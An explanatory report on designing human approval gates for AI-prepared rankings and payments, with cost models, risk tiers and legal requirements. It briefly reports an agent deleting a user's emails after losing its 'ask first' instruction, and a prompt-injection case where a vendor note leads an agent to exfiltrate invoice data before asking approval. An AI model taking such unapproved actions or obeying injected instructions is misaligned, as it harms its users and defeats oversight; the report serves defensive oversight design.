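# Human review gates for AI-generated rankings and financial decisions in operational workflows

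## What a human review gate is and where it sits in a workflow

A human review gate is a point in a workflow where work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects what an AI system proposes. Organisations use them where a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, sorts mail, ranks applicants or prepares payments. The gate is one form of human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Companies required a second signature on large cheques long before AI, but now a model often prepares the work that the person signs. The model may also run inside an agent, a program in which it picks the next step and carries it out with tools such as an email account or a payment system.

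*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes points for human intervention as normal in production systems, but they were rare in a study of publicly shared workflows. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 templates from n8n, a platform for connecting applications with little programming. In 167 templates (2.78%), a person had to act between the model and an outside action such as an email or a database update. In 1,592 (26.52%), the model's output went straight to the outside action, and in another 2,509 only automatic logic stood in between. Many templates are tutorials, and a company may add an approval step when it adapts one, so the figures don't show how common these steps are in the workflows companies run. A department that starts from a template will probably have to build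 its own gate.

### One department, three jobs

An imaginary purchasing and accounts-payable department chooses a company's suppliers and pays their bills. Its AI system labels 10,000 incoming messages a month with one of eight categories: invoice, payment query, change of supplier details, bid, delivery notice, contract question, complaint and other. It ranks 40 supplier bids to give a buyer a shortlist of five. It also prepares 400 supplier payments a month.

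On Monday a packaging supplier emails an invoice for €4,800. The system labels the message "invoice" and the mail software moves it to the invoice queue. The model extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account. Ordinary software then checks that no field is missing and that the invoice is not a duplicate, and the system schedules a €4,800 payment to that account in Thursday's payment run. Until the company's software sends the payment file to the bank on Thursday, a clerk can fix any mistake with a few keystrokes. Once the money moves, getting it back depends on the bank and the recipient's goodwill.

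Sending the file is the commit step, when an output takes effect outside the system. Until then, the payment line is only a proposal, although its wording is the same before and after. A gate must come before the commit step because a reviewer who first sees the payment on Friday can report a mistake but not prevent it. Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* uses the same order for an expense claim. The workflow validates the claim, waits up to seven days for an approver, and only then processes it.

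The commit step is harder to spot in the department's other two jobs. A wrong label usually sends a message to the wrong queue, where a clerk notices and moves it, but labelling becomes a commit step if someone sets the mail software to delete everything labelled "other". With the bids, the commit step may in practice come when the buyer opens only the top five, before the more obvious step of sending rejection letters to the 35 suppliers outside the shortlist.

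Automatic checks before the commit step help, but they check less than a reviewer does. Tang and colleagues examined one n8n invoice workflow that repairs badly formatted output, searches for duplicates and compares each invoice with existing database records. None of these steps fully validates the extracted data against the original invoice. If the model reads €4,800 as €48,000, the format and duplicate checks can miss the error because the amount is still a well-formed number and the invoice hasn't been paid before.

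### Why an instruction to ask first is not a gate

The easiest way to add a "gate" is to instruct the model to ask before it acts. In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, even though she had given it that instruction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost the instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can process at once. This is one person's account of one event, but the weakness is general because an instruction is part of the text the model processes, and it can drop out or lose its influence. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where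 possible, since safeguards in a prompt "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'".

The most direct system-level control is to keep the means of acting away from the agent. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that before agents, the person who approved a software change typically also held the login that authorised it. An agent may now hold that login while a person reviews the change in another window, so the change can go through without any approval. In their design a small separate program holds the credential, and it acts only after checking four things:

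- The workflow passed through the approval step required for the route it actually took.
- The approval came under the rules in force for this transaction.
- The item about to take effect is identical to the one approved, including any edits the reviewer made.
- Any reuse of an earlier approval, or any automatic approval, meets conditions set in advance.

A log entry reading "Alice approved" fails this test because it does not identify what Alice approved or under which rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried the design on synthetic workflow plans and records from public datasets, not in a working company, so the case for it rests mostly on its logic. That logic fails if the agent can reach the credential another way, and they note that coding agents typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach.

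In the purchasing department, the AI system can add lines to the payment run but has no bank login. A release program has the login and sends a line only if it finds an approval for the same supplier, account and amount. If the account number changes after the approval, the line goes back to the reviewer. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a related arrangement in which the workflow pauses until an approval application, which holds the credentials, signals it to continue.

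*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, also recommends that designers or operators, not the model, decide which payments go to the reviewer. One of the partners, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced the guidance on 1 May. AWS explains that hostile text inside a request could lead a model to mark that request as low-risk. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate this way.

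A review gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. AWS advises that these should normally stay blocked. Cloudflare's first code listing for the expense claim has no branch for a missing answer, but a later listing adds one that stops the run. Anyone who copies only the first listing would need to check what the workflow does if no answer has arrived by day eight.

### Four forms of human oversight

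Approval before action is the only one of the four forms below that puts a person in front of every commit step.

| Form | When the person acts | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Before each item takes effect | Errors the reviewer recognises | Errors that do not show in what the reviewer sees |
| Escalation of exceptions | Before an item takes effect, if a rule flags it | Recognisable errors among flagged items | Errors that look normal to the rule |
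| Live monitoring with power to stop | While the process runs | Further damage once someone notices | Acts that finish before anyone reacts |
| Sampling audit | After items take effect | Repeats of the same error | The error it finds |

Whether a review step is a gate depends on what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls an approval requirement a gate, because nothing goes out without the person, and a veto a switch, because the process runs unless someone interrupts it. If a department stops asking a manager to approve Thursday's payments and instead announces that they will go out at five o'clock unless the manager objects, it has replaced a gate with a switch, even though the screen may look almost the same. The middle tier in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* is not a gate either, because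 medium-risk actions go ahead with an operator aware of them.

A manager who approves a payment is checking it for errors and also accepting responsibility for it. Aalto University's course page *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* describes the difference as "review checks quality, while approval preserves authority." But a manager can only judge what is on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so neither reveals the damage done several steps earlier.

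Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny requests, half of which were forbidden. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 forbidden requests. Those who also saw its exact details, the user's original restriction and a full history of the steps approved 39 of 120. The volunteers came from social media, so I would not assume these rates apply to trained accounts staff.

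The volunteers came from social media rather than accounts offices, so the rates may not apply to trained staff, but the same problem exists in any accounts department. If someone changed the packaging supplier's bank account last week and nobody reviewed the change, Thursday's payment line still shows the right supplier and the right amount, even if the new account is wrong. Reviewers also tire, and Mitchell and colleagues describe people who approve prompt after prompt and stop looking closely.

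Escalation saves most of that effort by sending people only the items that trigger a rule. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists sensitive data, irreversible operations, and a confidence score below some threshold as typical triggers. The n8n invoice workflow sends ambiguous cases to a person over Slack, a workplace chat service. Items that aren't flagged get no human review, and the €48,000 misreading would probably not be flagged as ambiguous.

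Live monitoring depends on someone noticing in time and having a stop control that works. Yue noticed what the agent was doing but had to run to the computer it was operating on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). Even with a working control, attention fades over long quiet stretches, a problem that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces to 1997 research on automation. Monitoring is a poor fit for a payment file because the whole file can leave in one transmission.

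A sampling audit checks a random selection of finished items. If the department audits 20 of its 400 monthly payments, any particular wrong payment has a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the audit happens after the money has been sent. Baum and Laux therefore treat periodic review as a way to correct future decisions, except when someone reviews a batch before release and can still stop it. Audits suit work that is easy to undo. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a cross-section of these biweekly. Another 30% of tickets wait for an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%.

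### Basic terms and three claims to test

Closed classification means assigning each item one label from a fixed list, as when the system labels a message "payment query". Ranking means ordering items against each other, usually so that only those at the top receive something. Ordering the 40 bids is ranking, and the cut line falls after fifth place. A bid's position depends on the other 39, so one misread price can push a different supplier off the shortlist.

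A financial action is any step that moves money, commits to spending it, or changes who will be paid or how much. Replacing a supplier's bank account number is a financial action even though no money moves that day.

A consistency check tests whether outputs agree across repeats, rewordings, input orders or models. The department could run one by giving the model the same 40 bids in a different order and comparing the two shortlists. Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the model being tested. For a message, it could be the category that an experienced clerk assigns without seeing the model's label.

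With these terms, three claims about where the department needs gates become testable.

**Rankings and financial actions usually need a gate.** A payment is hard to reverse, and a mistake in a ranking can go unnoticed because nobody reopens the bids of, say, the 35 suppliers it dropped. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps people at both shortlisting and final selection. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the HR director authorises a ceiling for the month's bank transfer before each run of a payroll agent, and hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. This is a harder case because an error in one salary could still fit under the ceiling.

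**Closed classification often does not need a review gate.** Most wrong labels in the department are easy to fix, and clerks can measure how often they occur. Approving all 10,000 labels at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours a month, and a gate is worth having only if it prevents losses greater than its cost. A gate is more likely to be needed where a label triggers an action by itself.

**Consistency alone does not justify removing a gate**, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time. Tang and colleagues sorted their n8n workflows by task, in one case using fixed keyword rules that always give the same workflow the same label. This method was right for 81 of the 200 workflows that the researchers labelled by hand.

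## Deciding which steps need approval

A department deciding where gates belong first lists every step its AI system can take, including steps nobody expects it to take. LatticeFlow AI's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions*, a vendor's automated test for missing gates, shows the danger of an incomplete list. An operator names the high-risk actions, and the test calculates what share of them have a gate. In one example, the operator names wire transfers but forgets account closures, which the system can carry out without approval. The test still gives the best possible score, 1.0, and the missing gate appears only in a comment.

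The department then marks the commit step for each item and records who would bear the consequences of an error, whether anyone could undo it, how soon someone would notice it, and whether the same fault would repeat across many items. The table shows these entries for the purchasing department and for a customer service team that issues small refunds.

| Step | Commit step | Who bears an error | Can anyone undo it? | When would someone notice? | Would a fault repeat? |
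|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a message | Mail software moves it | The sender, who waits longer | Yes, by moving it back | Usually within a day | Yes, for similar messages |
| Refund $20 | Card company receives the order | Company or customer | Partly, with a second transaction | Perhaps never, if the refund is too generous | Yes, for similar claims |
| Change a supplier's bank account | System saves the new number | Supplier and company | Only until the next payment run | When the supplier complains | Yes, in every later payment |
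| Pay a supplier | Bank receives the file | Company | Only with help from the bank or recipient | Days or weeks later | Yes, for invoices with the same layout |
| Shortlist five bids | Buyer opens only those five | Company and dropped suppliers | Until the company signs a contract | Probably never | Yes, in later tenders |

It is easy to be too optimistic when filling in the "undo" column. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, argue that the existence of an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone. An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone has a full record of it and the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In one of their tests, an agent edited a file, and a later edit changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the file they tried, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit along with the agent's.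 Similarly, the supplier's old bank account number may still be in the log, but re-entering it doesn't recover a payment that has already gone to the wrong account.

The effects of the last two columns multiply. If the model misreads one supplier's invoice layout, the supplier sends ten invoices a week, and nobody notices for three weeks, that one fault produces 30 wrong payments.

### The cost rule

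A gate prevents a loss only when the proposal is wrong and the reviewer stops it. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is wrong, *L* the loss if the error goes through, *d* the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer stops) and *c* the cost of reviewing one item. Without a gate, the expected loss per item is *p* × *L*. With a gate, the errors that the reviewer misses still cost *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), and every item costs *c* to review. The gate therefore pays when:

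*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a more general rule, in which review is worthwhile when *c* + *rL* < *pL*, where *r* is the probability that an error remains after review. If reviewers miss some errors but never add new ones, *r* equals *p* × (1 − *d*), and the condition reduces to the rule above. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assumes the person is always right, so a model should hand over a decision whenever its chance of being correct is below 1 − *c*/*L*. This simpler rule leaves out the catch rate, which makes every gate look better than it is.

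The review cost *c* includes the reviewer's wages, the cost of delay, and the cost of wrong corrections. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the cost of asking a person as a fee plus a charge for each period spent waiting for the answer. For a supplier payment, a five-minute check at $36 an hour costs $3. If the wait costs another $2 on average, perhaps because the company misses some early-payment discounts, *c* is $5 before counting wrong corrections. These occur when reviewers sometimes change a proposal that was right, and Lonkar recommends counting them separately.

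### Four worked cases

The figures below are invented, but they are roughly the kind a department would have to estimate. The last column gives the catch rate at which the gate breaks even, *c* / (*p* × *L*).

| Step | *p* | *L* | *d* | Loss prevented per review | Review cost | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message label | 3% | $4 | 0.8 | $0.10 | $1 | None |
| Small refund | 3% | $20 | 0.6 | $0.36 | $1.50 | None |
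| Supplier payment | 0.5% | $12,000 | 0.6 | $36 | $5 | 8.3% |
| Supplier shortlist | 15% | $10,000 | 0.3 | $450 | $120 | 8% |

A gate on message labels loses money even if the reviewer is perfect, because a review costs $1 and the average label puts 12 cents at risk. The $1 cost assumes that a clerk has to leave other work, open the message and read it while the sender waits. If a clerk could check a label in ten seconds with no other delay, the cost would fall to about 10 cents and the gate would roughly break even. The refund gate more clearly loses money, since a perfect reviewer would save 60 cents at a cost of $1.50.

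The payment gate gains $31 per payment, or $12,400 a month across the department's 400 payments. But the assumed catch rate of 0.6 may be far too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding test in which people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Checking payments is a different job, but if accounts staff also had a catch rate of 0.136, each review would prevent about $8 in losses on average, and the gain would shrink to about $3 per payment. If the error rate were also half the assumed 0.5%, the gate would lose money.

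The assumed catch rate for the shortlist is low because a buyer who sees only five bids is unlikely to notice that one of the other 35 is better. The gate is still worth its cost because errors are common and expensive. At a catch rate of 0.136, it would prevent $204 in losses and cost $120.

A department may not have enough reviewers for every gate that would save more than it costs. It can prevent more loss by starting with the steps where each dollar of review saves the most. That dollar prevents $7.20 of loss on payments and $3.75 on shortlists. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a related idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. They assumed reviewers could check only a fifth of the answers, and compared a queue sorted by risk alone with one that also considered impact and how easily someone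 could fix the error. The top fifth of each queue contained almost the same number of wrong answers, but there were about 43 fixable errors in the risk-only queue's top fifth and about 102 in the other's.

No people took part in that test, and the benchmark's own rules determined what counted as fixable. Using the broader score also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to fix. A department that follows that score too closely could neglect its shortlists for the same reason. The department would do better to show the buyer some of the dropped bids, which should raise the catch rate.

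### Where the rule can mislead

**The error rate is often unknown.** A new system has no record, and even an error-free record leaves uncertainty. If the department checks 400 payments and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lonkar gives the formula for this limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of items checked. The payment gate stops being worthwhile only when the error rate *p* falls below about 0.07%. Showing that would take about 4,300 payments without an error, or almost eleven months of the department's work. Other decisions need much less evidence. The label gate is worthwhile only if more than 31% of labels are wrong, and a clerk who checks a hundred messages can usually tell whether the error rate is near that.

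**Rare large losses make up most of the average.** Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong payments cost about $2,020 each and the hundredth costs $1 million. The average loss is then about $12,000. At two wrong payments a month, the department would expect the million-dollar error about once in four years, so one year's records would probably not include it. An accountant who estimated *L* from those records would get about $2,020 and put the gate's benefit at about $6 instead of $36.

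The same problem affects accuracy scores. Lonkar proves that a system can beat another on a weighted average while doing worse on the most important measure. The paper therefore recommends a separate error limit for each critical field, such as the amount or the account number, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset errors in that field. Averages across many actions need similar care. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 agent actions and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions.

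**Repeated errors are correlated.** A wrong refund costs $20, but if the system misreads the returns policy and repeats the mistake 500 times, the company loses $10,000. Reviewing all 500 refunds would cost $750. It would be cheaper to hold the day's refunds whenever their total exceeds a limit and have a person check a few before any money is sent. Repetition also weakens the evidence for *p*, because a hundred invoices in one supplier's layout are closer to one test than to a hundred. The department also can't assume that a second model would catch the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are individually accurate.

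*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a model of errors that spread. Let *a* be the share of actions that run without review, *h* the expected harm from one of them, and β a measure of how strongly errors feed into later actions. The average cost per action is then:

(1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *h* × (1 + β*a*)

If errors don't spread, β is zero, and the cheapest choice is to review everything when *h*, the harm from a single action, exceeds *c*, the cost of checking it, and nothing when it doesn't. If errors do spread and *h* is below *c*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), up to a maximum of 1. In the book's example, *h* is a third of *c* and this share is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions even though *h* is less than *c*. Few departments could estimate β well enough to calculate the exact share, but the model gives a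 reason to keep some review on low-harm steps that feed into others.

**Harm to people cannot be measured only in money.** The $10,000 loss in the shortlist case covers only what the company might lose. If the system ranked job applicants instead, a rejected applicant could miss out on a job while the company lost nothing, and that harm has no agreed price to add to *L*. Canadian federal departments using the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* answer 65 risk questions, including some on rights, health, economic interests and how long the effects last. The score places the system in one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest levels.

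The questionnaire still adds everything into one total, so it has the weakness that Lonkar identified in weighted averages. The impact questions account for at most 52 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible impact score and no other points would get 31%, which is Level II, where the directive allows decisions without direct human involvement. A real system would almost certainly score points in other areas too, but a department that writes its own scoring sheet should still require a gate for any step that could seriously harm a person, whatever the total. Legal duties can also require human involvement regardless of the score.

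### Sorting steps into tiers

Nobody can redo this calculation for every message and payment, so organisations sort types of action into tiers. AWS publishes a scheme with three, based on impact and reversibility:

- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions go ahead.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator is aware of them.
- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person.

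Message labels fit the autonomous tier as long as they only move mail between queues. If the label "other" triggers deletion, the step moves up to the approve tier, although the department could avoid that by keeping those messages in a folder for 30 days instead. Payments and changes to bank details belong in the approve tier. The shortlist does too, even though the buyer can reopen it until the contract is signed, because the risk is high and nobody is likely to notice an error in time.

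Small refunds are harder to place. The company can't easily get the money back, so the AWS definition points to approval, but the cost rule shows that reviewing each one wastes money. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, which handle this better:

| Class | Default policy |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act |
| Restorable | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
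| Hard to recover | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Never act without a person |

A refund is compensable if the company can correct a mistaken one at a small, predictable cost. A manager could approve a budget of, say, $500 a day, and the system would stop when it reached the limit. But the classes describe only recovery, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action the company can compensate for may still do serious harm first. Assigning the classes also takes judgement. When one of the two authors reviewed draft classes for 148 software tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, the final class matched the draft for 75 tools and was stricter for 67. A department should therefore write down why it put each action in its tier.

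AWS's advice varies too. Its separate security guidance calls for one reviewer even on low-risk data changes, and stricter approval for financial transactions. A company that copies either scheme still has to decide what counts as low risk in its own work.

Any set of tiers also needs a default for actions that nobody listed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval pattern in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person. The forgotten account closure in LatticeFlow's example would then reach a reviewer. However, a short safe list produces many needless approval requests, and a very detailed one takes work to maintain.

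### Why the model's confidence is a poor way to sort

A model's stated confidence is at best an estimate of 1 − *p*, so skipping review for everything above a single threshold, say 95%, does not account for the loss, the catch rate or the cost of review. By the cost rule, the department can skip review when the probability of a correct answer is above 1 − *c* / (*L* × *d*). With the figures from the four cases, this is 69% for a message label and 99.93% for a supplier payment. A 95% threshold would send many labels to a clerk unnecessarily. It would also release payments with a 5% chance of error, where a $5 review would prevent an expected loss of $360.

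Stated confidence is also too inaccurate for a threshold like 99.93%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence averaged 88% but their accuracy was 79%, and their overconfidence grew as the questions got harder.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, and asked each model to act or hand the decision to a person. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. They also differed greatly in how cautious they were. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to ask once its expected accuracy passed 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, needed 91%. Two other models would have needed more than 100%, so they tended to ask however accurate they were. A company that let the model decide when to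 ask could change how much work its staff reviewed just by switching models.

Training on worked cost calculations helped one model in that study. It then made the right choice almost every time when told how accurate its prediction was likely to be (*p*), and about 84% of the time without that figure. The model could learn the arithmetic, but someone still had to supply *p*. Newer models may estimate *p* better, but a department would have to measure that on its own work.

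Confidence is more useful for choosing items within a tier. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that sends difficult e-commerce labelling tasks to people. It picked out 22% of 1,405 test items, and the basic model was right on only 40% of these, compared with 68% overall. If the department could find a group of messages with a similar 60% error rate, each $1 review would prevent an average loss of $1.92. Review could then save money on a few hundred messages, even if reviewing all 10,000 would lose money. However, about 22% of the answers the router let through were still wrong.

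For payments, the model's confidence should be able to trigger a review but not waive one. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent asks a person if its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. A $12,000 payment over the limit therefore goes to the clerk even when the model is 99.9% sure.

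## Where law and audit rules already require a person

Under the cost rule, a company can leave out a gate that costs more than it saves, but the law limits that choice for some decisions. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about people, and similar rules in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. US listed companies must also be able to show that management authorized their spending.

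The rules on automated decisions protect individuals, so they don't cover a purchasing department's ranking of 40 bids from limited companies. If the same software ranked 40 job applicants, several of these rules could apply. Some require a person to take part before the decision is made, while others give a rejected applicant the right to human review afterwards, which is not a review gate because the decision has already been made.

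### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Misfiling a complaint would rarely have effects significant enough to qualify.

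A company may fully automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An employer must therefore either involve a person before the decision takes effect, so that it is no longer solely automated, or rely on an exception and offer human review on request. It can't automate the decision and wait for complaints, because in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

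The article does not define human involvement. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say it must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" on 35 rejections without opening an application would fail this test.

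The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to *Automated individual decision-making* on the legal reference site Eduverse, which lists the EU version as still in force. The UK articles allow more automated decisions but define "solely automated" in much the same way, as having no "meaningful human involvement". The European Commission proposed rewording the EU article in November 2025, so employers should check for amendments.

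### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it gave only a broad outline and said its business partners made the decisions. By that reasoning, the score was only a preparatory step, and Article 22 did not apply to the agency.

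The court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The ruling also closed a gap, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its method and the bank generally could not, since it doesn't have the information.

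The judgment sets no percentage above which reliance becomes too strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the court took the referring court's description of how banks use scores, so another case could depend on different evidence about what lenders or employers do.

The case concerned credit, but its reasoning carries over to rankings fairly easily. Suppose a recruitment company ranks 40 applicants and the employer opens only the top five applications. No person took part in rejecting the other 35, so the employer has an Article 22 problem even without SCHUFA. The judgment adds a risk for the recruitment company, whose ranking may itself be a decision if its clients nearly always follow it. A gate that covers only the five shortlisted candidates does not protect the other 35, who are the ones with a reason to complain.

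An employer can check its own records for early signs that recruiters are simply following the ranking. If they have processed 1,000 applications and never advanced a candidate ranked below the cutoff, the employer will find it hard to argue that the ranking was only advice. A low rate of changes doesn't prove that recruiters deferred to the ranking, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate one. The employer needs a record of what the reviewer read to distinguish careful agreement from automatic acceptance.

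### The EU AI Act's oversight duty, now due in December 2027

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software that assesses people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud. Sorting ordinary business mail and paying suppliers are not on the list.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary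 competence, training and authority.

Neither article requires a person to approve every output. An employer could perhaps comply by monitoring the system live with the power to override it, but its rejections might still count as solely automated under the GDPR. A reviewer who merely confirms each result hardly serves Article 14's purpose. However, the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a regulator would have to judge the oversight by the reviewer's training, the screen they used and the time they had.

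These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market or in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer that keeps its current ranking tool unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. The postponement doesn't affect the GDPR.

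### California: a real reviewer takes the system out of scope

Regulations under California's consumer privacy law cover the use of automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business that already uses the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. The regulation, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), sets three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

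- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer who merely confirms the system's output fails the second condition. If the reviewer meets all three, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to that decision, so companies have a legal incentive to run a proper gate. As with the GDPR, a recruiter who analyses only the top five applications has probably not been involved in the decisions about the other 35.

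Without such a reviewer, the business must give notice before using the system, explain on request how the system reached a result, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), hiring tools used solely to assess ability to do the job are exempt from the opt-out and appeal requirement, provided that they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Small businesses may also be exempt, because the privacy law covers a company only if it has roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

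### Colorado: a reviewer does not remove the duties

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before ever applying it. The governor signed the narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, and covers the areas on California's list plus insurance and essential public services. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

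The law applies when an AI output "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The statute lists ranking, scoring and classifying among the ways it can do so, and a shortlist of job applicants clearly fits. ZwillGen, another law firm, says human review does not automatically exempt a company, although the company might argue that its system has no material influence if a reviewer independently judges every case.

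The organisation must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the system's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. These include human review and reconsideration on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute thus doesn't require a human review gate before the decision.

This law's definition of meaningful human review is the most detailed of the laws discussed here. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, and consider the available, relevant primary evidence. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors. The reviewer must not "default to the system output", so a person who merely confirms it does not meet the definition.

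The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. An interim draft of 6 October would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger it, and this would happen more often as the software became more accurate.

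That is a fair criticism of the test, but the company can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Only the company is likely to have such evidence. The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October, so a company should check the final text before designing its records around this version.

Under the statute, administrative routing and customer service triage are not consequential decisions unless they materially influence someone's access to a covered service. The law would cover software that labels insurance claims "pay" or "deny" but not the purchasing department's eight labels, although both use closed classification.

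### What listed companies must show about payments

The Securities Exchange Act requires US listed companies to maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance, among other things, that transactions and access to company assets follow management's "general or specific authorization". Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, management assesses its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor also assesses them.

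Because authorisation can be "general or specific", a finance director could authorise the system in advance to pay every invoice under $500 that matches an approved order. No statute requires a person to look at each one. But the authorisation must come from someone entitled to give it, and the system must not be able to exceed it.

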